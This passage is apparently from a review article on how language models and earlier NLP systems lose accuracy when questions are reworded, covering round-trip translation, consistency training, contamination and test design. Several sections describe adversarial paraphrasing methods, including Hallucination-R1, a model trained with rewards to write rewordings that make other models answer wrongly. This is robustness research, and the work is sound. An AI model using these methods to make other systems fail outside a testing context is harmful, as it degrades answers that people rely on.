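These percentages are probably somewhat high, because the program picked rules that caused failures on the same questions the researchers used to count failures. Some of the changed answers are also partly right. When "What has been the result of this publicity?" became "What's been the result of this publicity?", BiDAF's answer shrank from "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct" to "teacher misconduct", which would still get an F1 of 0.57.

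The rules in the table contract a verb, swap or add one word, change a spelling or double a question mark, but none restructures the sentence. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that translation tends to keep the sentence structure and so misses some failures. A model that passes this test may still fail when someone restructures the question.

### Comparison with human testers

Ribeiro and colleagues compared the search with people in two experiments. In one, crowd workers had ten attempts to make the model fail by rewording an item it had answered correctly. The other two approaches used either the search's highest-scoring candidate or the best of its top five, as chosen by other workers. A separate group judged whether each rewrite kept the original meaning. The table gives the share of 300 comparisons in which each approach found a valid failure.

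| Approach | Picture questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| People writing their own | 34% | 25% |
| Program alone | 36% | 26% |
| Program, with people choosing | 45% | 33% |

People and the program often broke the model on different items. On picture questions, the program's successful rewrites differed from the originals by an average of 6 characters, compared with 18 for people's. The program rarely finds restructurings like one person's change from "Where is the blue van?" to "What is the blue van's location?"

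In the other experiment, 26 people with graduate-level training in machine learning or language processing wrote up to 10 rules per task, then reviewed 20 rules from the program. The rules they wrote broke 3.0 percent of the correct predictions on picture questions and 3.3 percent on film reviews, compared with 14.2 and 10.9 percent for the program's rules that they accepted. Reviewing rules also took less time than writing them.

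But on picture questions, the experts accepted an average of only 8.7 of the 20 rules, compared with 17.3 on film reviews. One rejected rule deleted "on" after a verb, turning "What are the planes parked on?" into "What are the planes parked?" The rejected rules had all passed the automatic filter, so the numbers would mean little without the human check.

### Retraining on the rules

To repair the models, Ribeiro and colleagues took the rules that at least 20 of the experts had accepted, four for picture questions and 16 for film reviews. They applied these rules to the training data, added the results to the originals and retrained the models. Then they applied the same rules to validation items that the models had answered correctly. The error rate on the altered items fell from 12.6 to 1.4 percent for picture questions and from 12.6 to 3.4 percent for film reviews, while accuracy on the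 unaltered items barely changed.

The retrained picture model had therefore learned that "colour" means "color" and that "What's" means "What is". That may be enough for a developer with a known list of faults. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model got any better with rewordings outside the four rules, which matters to someone who wants a model that copes with rewording in general.

### Adding whole round trips to the training data

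Developers can also put the rewrites into the training data instead of extracting rules from them. Iyyer and colleagues did this with their Czech round trips. On pairs of short, simple sentences, the share of items that at least one of ten rewrites could break fell from 20.4 to 11.2 percent. On film reviews it went from 20.2 to 20.0 percent, and accuracy on the original reviews dropped from 83.1 to 82.3 percent.

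They suggest that the round trips varied the syntax too little to help on film reviews. Their syntax-controlled paraphrases helped there, cutting the broken share from 41.8 to 31.4 percent, though again only against paraphrases of the same kind. But the round trips that broke the classifier mostly swapped words, so it isn't obvious why a lack of syntactic variety would stop it from learning to handle them.

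Bad rewrites may be part of the explanation. Nearly a third of the film-review rewrites that fooled the classifier no longer matched their original labels, so even a perfect classifier would have been marked wrong on them. The training rewrites presumably contained similar errors, so the classifier would have learned from some wrong labels.

Tang, Ma and colleagues (2020) tried a larger version of the picture experiment in *Semantic Equivalent Adversarial Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering*. They paraphrased questions with French and Portuguese round trips, ranked the paraphrases by Ribeiro and colleagues' score, heavily penalised any with more than four edits, and kept the best one for each question. The new training data combined these paraphrases with slightly altered image data.

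| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original questions | 63.3% | 65.2% |
| Accuracy, rewritten questions | 54.0% | 63.2% |
| Answers that change after rewriting | 36.7% | 18.8% |

The loss from rewriting shrank from 9.3 points to 2.0. The researchers didn't test the question and image changes separately on rewrites, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the rewritten questions. Leaving out the rewritten questions lowered the score on the original questions by only 0.1 points.

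Four people judged 100 of the rewrites and considered 84 percent of them similar in meaning to the originals. If the other 16 percent had different meanings, training on them taught the model to give the original answer to a different question. This makes a model more overstable, and a round-trip test can't distinguish overstability from a real improvement.

Yu and colleagues also trained QANet on round-trip translations, but to improve accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions rather than resistance to rewording. Adding passages translated into French and back raised F1 from 82.7 to 83.2. More French rewrites didn't help, but adding German ones raised F1 to 83.4. The best result, 83.8, came from sampling original, French and German examples in a 3:1:1 ratio. When they instead doubled the share of French rewrites, F1 fell to 83.1, which they attributed to translation errors.

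They also report good scores on Jia and Liang's passages with distracting sentences and suggest that the noisy rewrites made the model more robust. But they give no score on these passages for a QANet trained without rewrites, so their results don't support the suggestion. In any case, distracting sentences test for overstability, not brittleness.

Adding round-trip translations to the training data can also make a model less robust. *Grounding Description-Driven Dialogue State Trackers with Knowledge-Seeking Turns* (2023) reports this for models that read short descriptions of the details a user may supply, such as a departure station, after adding descriptions translated through French and Russian. The paper suggests that the new descriptions added little variety, since translations through well-resourced languages such as French stay close to the original. Translating through harder languages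 changes the wording more but loses the meaning. Through Japanese, "Station where the bus is leaving from" became "Bus departure/arrival station", and "Station where the bus is going to" became just "bus station".

### Training for consistent answers

Recent work on language models mostly uses paraphrases written by other language models. *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing* (Gan and Ng, 2019) had already used a purpose-built paraphraser. The newer methods also train the model to respond consistently to different wordings of the same input.

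Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained three small models to restate a multiple-choice question, paraphrase it and check that the answer stayed the same before giving it. Consistency across three wordings improved in five of six combinations of model and subject. Llama-3.1-8B became more consistent in mathematics, but its accuracy there fell from 73.8 to 68.5 percent. Choi calls this decline minor, though it is as large as many of the losses that paraphrase tests are designed to detect.

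Choi had also selected the questions because Llama-3.1-8B answered them inconsistently. Some of the model's improvement could therefore be chance, since almost any change to it would make its answers more consistent on the questions where they had varied most. The same two models, from Google and Anthropic, wrote the paraphrases for both training and testing.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward, allows a more direct approach. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) applies it to systems that look up documents before answering. The model answers n wordings of a question g times each. An answer's reward is its average similarity to the answers given to the other wordings:

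r_ij = [1 / ((n − 1) × g)] × Σ_{u ≠ i} Σ_m sim(o_ij, o_um)

Here o_ij is the j-th answer to wording i, and the similarity is a simple form of BLEU. Suppose a model answers three wordings with "Paris", "Paris" and "Lyon". Each "Paris" matches one of the two other answers and gets a reward of 0.5, while "Lyon" matches neither and gets 0. If the model answered "Lyon" all three times, each answer would get the full reward of 1, even if the right answer was Paris. For questions with short answers, the researchers therefore added a second reward for matching the gold answer.

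On TriviaQA, the reinforcement learning raised agreement between answers, as measured by an LLM judge, from 77.8 to 91.3 percent, and exact-match accuracy on the original questions from 56 to 77 percent. Ordinary training on paraphrased questions with their gold answers lowered agreement to 58.2 percent and accuracy to 24 percent. On three other short-answer datasets, ordinary training improved agreement, but by less than the reinforcement learning did.

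Tests on a smaller model compared the two rewards separately and together. Agreement between answers was 79.0 percent with the consistency reward alone, 75.0 percent with the accuracy reward alone and 81.8 percent with both. Accuracy was also highest with both, so adding the consistency reward didn't reduce accuracy in this experiment.

*Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) extends a related reward to several languages. A model answers the same question repeatedly and gets a higher reward when its final answers agree, even when the correct answer is unknown. Because the reward doesn't depend on whether the shared answer is correct, training can also reinforce mistakes.

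### Hallucination-R1

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a model to write the paraphrases that break other models. Ribeiro and colleagues' program had to generate candidates and test them one by one, whereas this model learns from earlier failures which kinds of wording are likely to work. It is a 3-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5, and its training has two stages:

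1. **Learning to paraphrase.** For each question, the model writes a group of candidates. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3, decides whether each one keeps the meaning. Those that don't earn nothing. Those that do earn 1 point plus a bonus for differing from the rest of the group.
2. **Learning to cause errors.** A second model, which had answered the original question correctly, now answers the paraphrase. If its answer is still right, the paraphrase earns nothing. If the answer is partly or completely wrong, the paraphrase earns 1 or 2 extra points. It must still keep the meaning to earn anything.

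Without the first stage, the model would rarely earn a reward, because too many of its paraphrases would change the meaning. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the judge accepted 64.7 percent of paraphrases before training, 80.4 percent after the first stage and 87.5 percent after the second. People who checked paraphrases of 100 questions accepted 83 percent, so the model wasn't just exploiting the judge's errors.

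The resulting wordings aren't typical of what users write, because the prompt suggests double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. The special training may also be unnecessary if a stronger model writes the paraphrases. With one paraphrase per question, DeepSeek-V3 without this training caused a 7-billion-parameter model to miss 50.8 percent of the TruthfulQA questions it had originally answered correctly, compared with 45.5 percent for Hallucination-R1.

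Yu, Wu and colleagues then trained another model, Qwen3-8B, on Hallucination-R1's paraphrases of questions from the factual dataset SimpleQuestions, paired with the gold answers. To test it, they had four different models write eight paraphrases of each question and kept those judged to have the same meaning. The table gives the share of questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly in every wording, and in at least one.

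| Who wrote the test paraphrases | Every wording, before → after | At least one, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination-R1 | 6.1% → 16.9% | 38.3% → 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7% → 18.3% | 42.0% → 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.3% → 18.7% | 41.2% → 35.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.8% → 19.1% | 40.8% → 35.9% |

The trained model answered fewer questions correctly overall, but was more reliable across wordings. The share of questions it answered correctly in every wording rose by about 11 points on Hallucination-R1's own paraphrases, by more than 12 on those from DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B, and by 8 on Qwen3-8B's. This is good evidence that the model hadn't merely adapted to one paraphraser. On a second dataset, PopQA, the same share rose by 3 to 5 points.

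The experiment did not compare this training with training on the original questions or on ordinary paraphrases of them. Much of the gain might come from extra training on this kind of question, whatever the wording, so the evidence for using deliberately difficult paraphrases is still weak. The researchers call this part of their work preliminary.

### Why the test needs other paraphrases

A model trained on round trips can improve by learning how translated English differs from other English. Artetxe and colleagues found clear signs of this in entailment experiments. They wrote 2,490 new sentence pairs in Spanish and had both people and a machine translate them into English. They then compared RoBERTa models trained on original English with models trained on English that had been translated into Spanish or Finnish and back.

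| Training text | Original English test | New test, human translation | New test, machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 92.1% | 78.7% | 79.0% |
| Round trip through Spanish | 91.9% | 80.3% | 80.5% |
| Round trip through Finnish | 91.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

Tests on untranslated text showed that training on round trips helped only when the test text was translated. A developer who tested only on translated text would have wrongly concluded that the models were better at entailment in general. Switching to a different translator wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the advantage held for human translations too.

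The round-trip models were also worse at some distinctions that matter in questions. In addition to the drop on opposites, the Finnish version of RoBERTa scored 57.2 percent on a test of reasoning about numbers, compared with 65.7 percent for the ordinary version. A developer who measures only consistency would miss such a loss. Artetxe and colleagues replaced the original training text with round-trip translations, so training on both might do less damage.

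A proper test of a repair therefore needs several sets of questions, none of which the model has seen in any wording during training.

| Test questions | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| Rewrites from the translator used in training | Whether the model learned from the training at all |
| Rewrites from another translator and pivot language | Whether the gain extends beyond one translator |
| Paraphrases that people wrote directly in English | Whether the gain extends beyond translated text |
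| Unaltered originals | Whether ordinary accuracy has suffered |
| Questions edited so that the answer changes | Whether the model has become overstable |

Human paraphrases are the most expensive to collect, but some already exist. *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, by Shah, Chen and colleagues, provides three human rewordings of each of 40,000 questions about pictures. The questions come from the same dataset used by Tang and colleagues, who measured resistance to rewording only on their own round-trip translations.

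The developer should also train a second copy of the model for just as long on the original questions alone. If that copy improves as much on the human paraphrases, the rewrites didn't cause the improvement.

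## How much accuracy models lose, and why

Recent language models usually lose between zero and about six points of accuracy when their input is reworded in ordinary ways. Some researchers report much larger losses, but mostly on wordings chosen because they cause errors. Few of these measurements used round-trip translation; most used paraphrases written by language models or people. Each method introduces different errors, so a three-point loss in one study may not mean the same as a three-point loss in another.

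### SQuAD questions in 2019

Gan and Ng tested three reading-comprehension systems on SQuAD questions that a neural paraphraser had reworded. The changes were small. For example, when "What was happening to subscriber numbers" became "What was going on with subscriber numbers", one system changed its answer from "flattened", which was correct, to "growth". Two crowd workers checked each reworded question, and Gan and Ng kept only the 1,062 that both workers judged to have the same meaning as the original.

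They also wrote 56 misleading paraphrases by hand, using words that appeared near a wrong answer in the passage. One passage said that *Doctor Who* instalments had "been televised since 1963" and that high-definition filming began in 2009. When "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?" was reworded as "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", the model's answer changed from 2009 to 1963.

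| System | Exact match, ordinary paraphrases | Exact match, misleading paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.6% → 79.9% | 82.1% → 57.1% |
| DrQA | 67.3% → 65.3% | 71.4% → 39.3% |
| BiDAF | 67.8% → 63.8% | 75.0% → 30.4% |

The losses of two to four points on ordinary paraphrases are fairly good evidence of brittleness, because people had checked that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. The results on misleading paraphrases show that all three systems relied heavily on matching words, but they don't show how often a user's own wording would cause the same failure.

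Round trips became easy to add to such tests in 2021, when Dhole, Gangal and colleagues published *NL-Augmenter*. They collected code from researchers for 117 ways of altering text, including round trips through many languages, and used some of these to test popular models of the time. They deliberately accepted "quasi-paraphrases", which need not be strictly equivalent to the original, and gave contributors a label for methods that might alter the meaning. A loss measured with these tools therefore can't count as brittleness until someone has checked that the rewrites keep the original meaning.

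### MMLU questions returned from Chinese

The most informative recent figures for round trips come from the May 2026 study by Lin and colleagues. They mainly wanted to know whether translated benchmarks help models by preserving traces of the original English, rather than how brittle the models are.

The researchers took four questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 228 in all, and 100 items from Belebele, a reading test. Both benchmarks already had Chinese versions, so they only had to translate these back into English, using a DeepSeek model. They then gave three OpenAI models both the original English questions and the back-translated ones.

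They discarded items with a BLEU score below 30 out of 100, which left 213 MMLU questions and 87 reading items. They also left out any item for which they couldn't read a model's answer to both versions.

| Benchmark | Model | Items | Original | Returned | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | gpt-4o | 209 | 81.8% | 78.9% | 10 | 4 |
| MMLU | gpt-4o-mini | 209 | 74.6% | 74.2% | 11 | 10 |
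| MMLU | gpt-5.4-mini | 169 | 87.6% | 82.8% | 12 | 4 |
| Belebele | gpt-4o | 87 | 97.7% | 95.4% | 2 | 0 |
| Belebele | gpt-4o-mini | 87 | 95.4% | 95.4% | 2 | 2 |
| Belebele | gpt-5.4-mini | 82 | 97.6% | 96.3% | 2 | 1 |

The three models lost an average of 2.2 points (95 percent interval 0.1 to 4.4). This result depends considerably on gpt-5.4-mini, which sometimes returned an empty response, probably because it had used up its token allowance on reasoning. Without that model, the average loss is 1.5 points (−0.8 to 3.9), which is not distinguishable from zero. For MMLU alone, with all three models, the loss is 2.6 points (−0.2 to 5.4).

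A small loss in accuracy is the most plausible interpretation, but the sample is too small to establish it. At gpt-4o's rate of flips, a tester would need more than 600 questions, about three times as many as the study had, to have a good chance of detecting a loss of 2.9 points.

The BLEU cut-off adds uncertainty because, like any minimum BLEU score, it can reject good paraphrases and keep reversed questions. It did remove the two items with a mismatched Chinese version, which scored 2.5 and 4.1. Lin and colleagues had planned a second check based on word vectors, but the model it needed didn't fit on their disk.

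### Paraphrases written by language models

Romanou and colleagues tested more models, using paraphrases that GPT-4o had written directly in English. GPT-4o reworded questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in three styles: changing the words, changing the syntax, or paraphrasing freely. The researchers compared the paraphrases with six kinds of word-level noise, including typos, missing function words and stray spaces.

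The table shows the average loss for the most damaging paraphrase style and the most damaging kind of noise.

| Model | Original accuracy | Loss, paraphrases | Loss, word-level noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 0.38 | 6.49 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 5.66 | 9.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 0.49 | 7.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 0.88 | 7.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | gain of 1.92 | 7.08 |
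| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | gain of 1.78 | 9.42 |

For most of these models, a competent paraphrase reduced accuracy far less than noise did. GPT-5 looks like the exception, but its result is hard to interpret. It lost 5.66 points, with a wide interval of 0.7 to 12.4 because the loss varied so much between benchmarks. It also ran with minimal reasoning, which probably explains why its initial accuracy was lower than that of a 32-billion-parameter open model.

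Taking the worst result in each group also exaggerates the difference between paraphrases and noise, because there were three paraphrase styles and six kinds of noise. On average, GPT-5 lost 5.0 points on paraphrases and 5.5 on noise, while Opus lost 0.1 on paraphrases and 3.2 on noise.

GPT-5 also lost 3.7 points when the only change was extra spaces around punctuation, and 4.0 points when a persona was added to the prompt. So its loss on paraphrases may come less from the new wording than from a general sensitivity to prompt changes, or from an unusually good single run on the originals. The figures don't justify saying that GPT-5 is fifteen times as brittle as Opus.

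Noise can also lower a score without affecting a model's understanding. On a set of programming tasks, word-level noise cut Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37.2 to 0.9 percent. The models copied broken-up words from the prompt into their code, which then wouldn't run.

Paraphrases designed to cause errors reduce accuracy more. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-5 on paraphrases from their Hallucination-R1 model, using three sets of factual questions. Of the questions GPT-5 had originally answered correctly, it got 6.2 to 9.9 percent wrong when given one paraphrase of each, and 14.6 to 26.0 percent wrong on at least one of five paraphrases. These figures count only changes from right to wrong, so they will be higher than the net loss of accuracy.

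Yu and colleagues cite *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that paraphrasing can substantially lower performance. Romanou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sun, Shaib and Wallace, which found consistent losses on MMLU with paraphrases written by people. But that study reworded the instructions rather than the questions.

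Developers have since released stronger models than any of these, and the figures may not apply to them.

### The same test with two translators

Frank and Afli provide the clearest evidence that the choice of translator affects the measured loss. They tested embedding models on tasks such as searching, sorting and grouping texts. They ran three of the models on the same 19 English tests after two language models had rewritten the texts. The average score on the original texts was 70.45 out of 100.

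The table also shows how LLM judges rated each model's rewrites, on a scale of 1 to 5, in a separate trial on pairs of short sentences.

| Model that rewrote the texts | Round trip: loss | Round trip: rating | Paraphrase: loss | Paraphrase: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 2.96 | 4.29 | 3.95 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.40 | 3.93 | 2.32 | 4.73 |

Changing the translator raised the accuracy loss by nearly half, although the embedding models were the same. Round trips also looked milder than direct paraphrases when Gemma was the translator, but harsher when Qwen was.

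In both comparisons, the better-rated rewrites caused the smaller loss, so poor rewrites may account for some of the loss. But a rewrite that barely changes the text is also likely to get a good rating and cause little loss. This could explain Qwen's result for paraphrases, since Yu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B tends to produce near-copies.

Ratings of individual round trips suggest a similar link, since the rewrites that people rated lower tended to lie further from the original in one embedding model's vector space (rank correlation −0.47). Rewrites identical to the original probably contribute to that correlation, because their distance is zero.

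### Changed meaning

The simplest explanation for a loss is that some rewritten questions no longer have the same answer. With the invented accuracies from the filtering example, 80 percent on sound rewrites and 30 percent on faulty ones, a model would appear to lose 2.2 points if only 4.4 percent of the rewrites were faulty. That would be about 13 of the 296 items in the study by Lin and colleagues, so mistranslation alone could account for the study's whole average loss.

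To control for faulty rewrites, researchers can have people read the rewrites and remove the faulty ones, then recompute both scores on the remaining questions. An automatic check may not be enough. When Lin and colleagues had a language model reword 119 Chinese questions, a second model approved all the rewrites. Two people then checked a sample of 50. One rejected a single question, which had lost the list of statements it asked about. The other rejected four, for reasons that included the differences between "half-sister" and "step-sister" and between "state" and "nation", either of which could change the answer to a law question.

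Good machine translation doesn't always lower scores. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) took 25 questions in 43 languages from PISA, an international test for 15-year-olds, and compared the official human translations with Google Translate versions. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 96.6 percent on the human translations and 97.4 percent on the machine ones. GPT-5.1 scored 95.7 and 96.1 percent.

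Those scores leave little room for a difference, but GPT-5.1 without reasoning also did no worse on the machine translations (79.8 against 78.9 percent). The experiment used one translation step rather than two, and 25 questions can't represent every kind of exam, but the result suggests that a strong translator can handle carefully written questions without measurable harm, at least on average.

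### Unnatural English

A rewrite can keep the original's meaning and still be awkward to read. A model that fails on an awkward rewrite has a weakness, but it matters less to users who write normal English.

To check whether awkward phrasing causes some of the loss, a tester can have someone smooth out the awkward phrases without restoring the original wording. If the loss shrinks, the awkwardness caused part of it. The tester can also compare the results with those for human paraphrases of the same questions, as long as these change the wording about as much as the round trips do.

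Lin and colleagues ran a similar test in Chinese, using the 119 questions reworded to sound more natural than the original translations. Five models gained 10.3 points on questions that the researchers classed as having many traces of English, and lost 1.5 points on those classed as having few. This looks like strong evidence that unnatural wording had been lowering the models' scores.

But the researchers had formed the two groups from the models' answers. The first group contained questions that all three OpenAI models had answered correctly in English and at least one had answered incorrectly in Chinese. The second contained questions that all three had answered correctly in both languages. These three models were also among the five in the experiment, so on a second attempt their scores on the first group were likely to rise and their scores on the second could only fall, even if the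 rewording did nothing. Across all the questions, the gain was 2.5 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.1.

Yu and colleagues compared two groups of paraphrases, some that had made a small Qwen model fail and some that hadn't. The groups overlapped heavily in length and in how deeply their grammar was nested, so longer or more complicated sentences can't explain most of the failures.

### Lost cues

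Sometimes a model loses accuracy because the rewrite removes a shortcut it had used to find the right answer. In a reading test, the question may share several words with the sentence that contains the answer, and in a multiple-choice test, the right option may repeat a phrase from the question. A model that relied on such a cue will do worse after rewriting, but its original score was too high as a measure of its understanding.

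The effect is strongest in the *Doctor Who* question, because the new wording also pointed to the wrong answer. Round-trip translation isn't designed to do this, but it can replace a shared word by chance.

Lin and colleagues tested for cues by having a language model rate how visible they were in a small sample of questions, then comparing the ratings with the models' accuracy losses. The comparison was uninformative because, for 25 of the 26 questions with complete ratings, the original and returned versions received the same rating.

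A better control uses two sets of paraphrases. One changes the words that the question shares with the passage or the right option, and the other keeps those words and changes a similar number of others. If most of the accuracy loss occurs in the first set, the model was probably relying on the shared words. The replacements still need to be common synonyms, since an obscure one would make the question harder for anybody.

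### Memorised wording

Benchmark questions are often available online, so a model's training data may include them and their answers, a problem called contamination. If the model has memorised a question's exact wording, a rewrite may make the answer harder to recall. Accuracy then falls because memorisation had inflated the score on the original questions.

Rewriting doesn't reliably remove this advantage, because some of what a model learns from a test question survives even translation. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four small models on Arabic translations of test questions, then tested them on the English originals. All the models also received English training data. The table gives their MMLU accuracy when the training data included none or all of the Arabic questions.

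| Model | No Arabic test questions | All of them |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |

Every model's accuracy rose with each increase in exposure. Two common checks mostly failed to detect the contamination. One of them, which looks for text that is suspiciously predictable to the model, did worse than chance on MMLU.

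Memorisation may not explain the whole gain. The models with more exposure also had more practice with multiple-choice questions, and the experiment had no comparison group that practised on Arabic questions from outside the test. Practice with the format could easily have helped Gemma, which started below the 25 percent expected from guessing. On a reading test, two models improved, but Mistral's score fell sharply when it trained on all the Arabic items.

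Even so, the experiment suggests that round trips can't reliably clear a model of contamination. If a model can benefit from having seen a question in Arabic, it can probably also benefit from having seen it in slightly different English. A small loss after rewriting may mean that the model understands the question however it is worded, or that it has memorized the answer and can still recall it when the wording changes.

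New questions, which the model can't have seen, are the best control. The tester writes them, translates them round-trip, and compares the drop in accuracy with the drop on the published questions. A smaller drop on the new questions suggests that familiarity helped the model on the published originals.

Comparing the loss in accuracy on old and new questions is safer than comparing scores, because two sets of questions are rarely equally hard. Lin and colleagues compared scores on translated MMLU with scores on exam questions originally written in Chinese. The three OpenAI models did about equally well on both. DeepSeek's model scored 7.8 points higher on the Chinese exams, and Alibaba's qwen-max scored 12.5 points higher. The comparison can't show whether those two models handle natural Chinese better than translated Chinese or know more about the subjects of Chinese exams.

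Frank and Afli looked for contamination by comparing datasets known to be in an embedding model's training data with other datasets. Rewriting lowered scores by an average of 8.4 points on the known datasets and 8.8 points on the others, so training on a dataset didn't make the losses larger. But these averages cover eight kinds of rewriting, including translation into other languages, and developers don't disclose all their training data.

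### Why a rewrite can make a question easier

All three styles of paraphrase raised the scores of both Llama 3.1 models by 1.8 to 3.2 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model standardises the wording when it paraphrases, which makes the question easier to process, or because the tested model does better on text written by another model.

Both could apply to round trips, since translation also tends to produce common wording and many testers now use language models as translators. A translator may also correct a typo, resolve an ambiguity, drop a distracting detail or, in the worst case, add a clue to the answer.

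However, the gain may depend more on the prompt than on the question's wording. When Romanou and colleagues added solved examples to the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B lost 3.3 to 4.3 points on paraphrases instead of gaining about two. If the paraphrases were generally clearer, they should have helped with or without the examples. Perhaps they affected how reliably the model gave its answer in the required form, which the examples would also affect.

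To find out why a score rose, the tester should read the items that flipped from wrong to right and check whether more answers became readable. Asking people to paraphrase the same questions can show whether the gain depends on machine-written text. These checks are worth doing even if the score didn't rise, because gains on questions that became easier can offset real failures and leave a net loss near zero.

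### Separating the causes in one test

Testers can combine several of these controls. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 published questions, people reject 50 of the rewrites because the meaning has changed. The tester then collects human paraphrases of the other 950 questions and writes 950 new questions on the same subjects.

| Questions | Original wording | Round trip | Human paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
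| All 1,000 published questions | 80.0% | 74.0% | – |
| The 950 with sound rewrites | 80.5% | 76.5% | 79.0% |
| 950 new questions, sound rewrites only | 80.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

Models lose 6.0 points of accuracy on the full set of published questions. They lose 4.0 when the tester leaves out the faulty rewrites, so changed meaning accounts for about two points. On human paraphrases of the same questions, they lose only 1.5 points. The other 2.5 points come from problems specific to the round trips, such as awkward English or the loss of cues that the human paraphrases kept.

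Human paraphrases lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on the new questions and 1.5 points on the published ones. The one-point difference is probably due to the model's familiarity with the published wording. The 0.5-point drop is the best estimate of how much accuracy the model loses when a person rewords an unfamiliar question.

This estimate is still very uncertain. If 8.4 percent of the answers flip, as in the earlier 500-question example, a tester would need about 26,000 questions to reliably detect a half-point loss. With 950 questions, the tester could report that most of the six-point loss had other causes, but not that the model is brittle.
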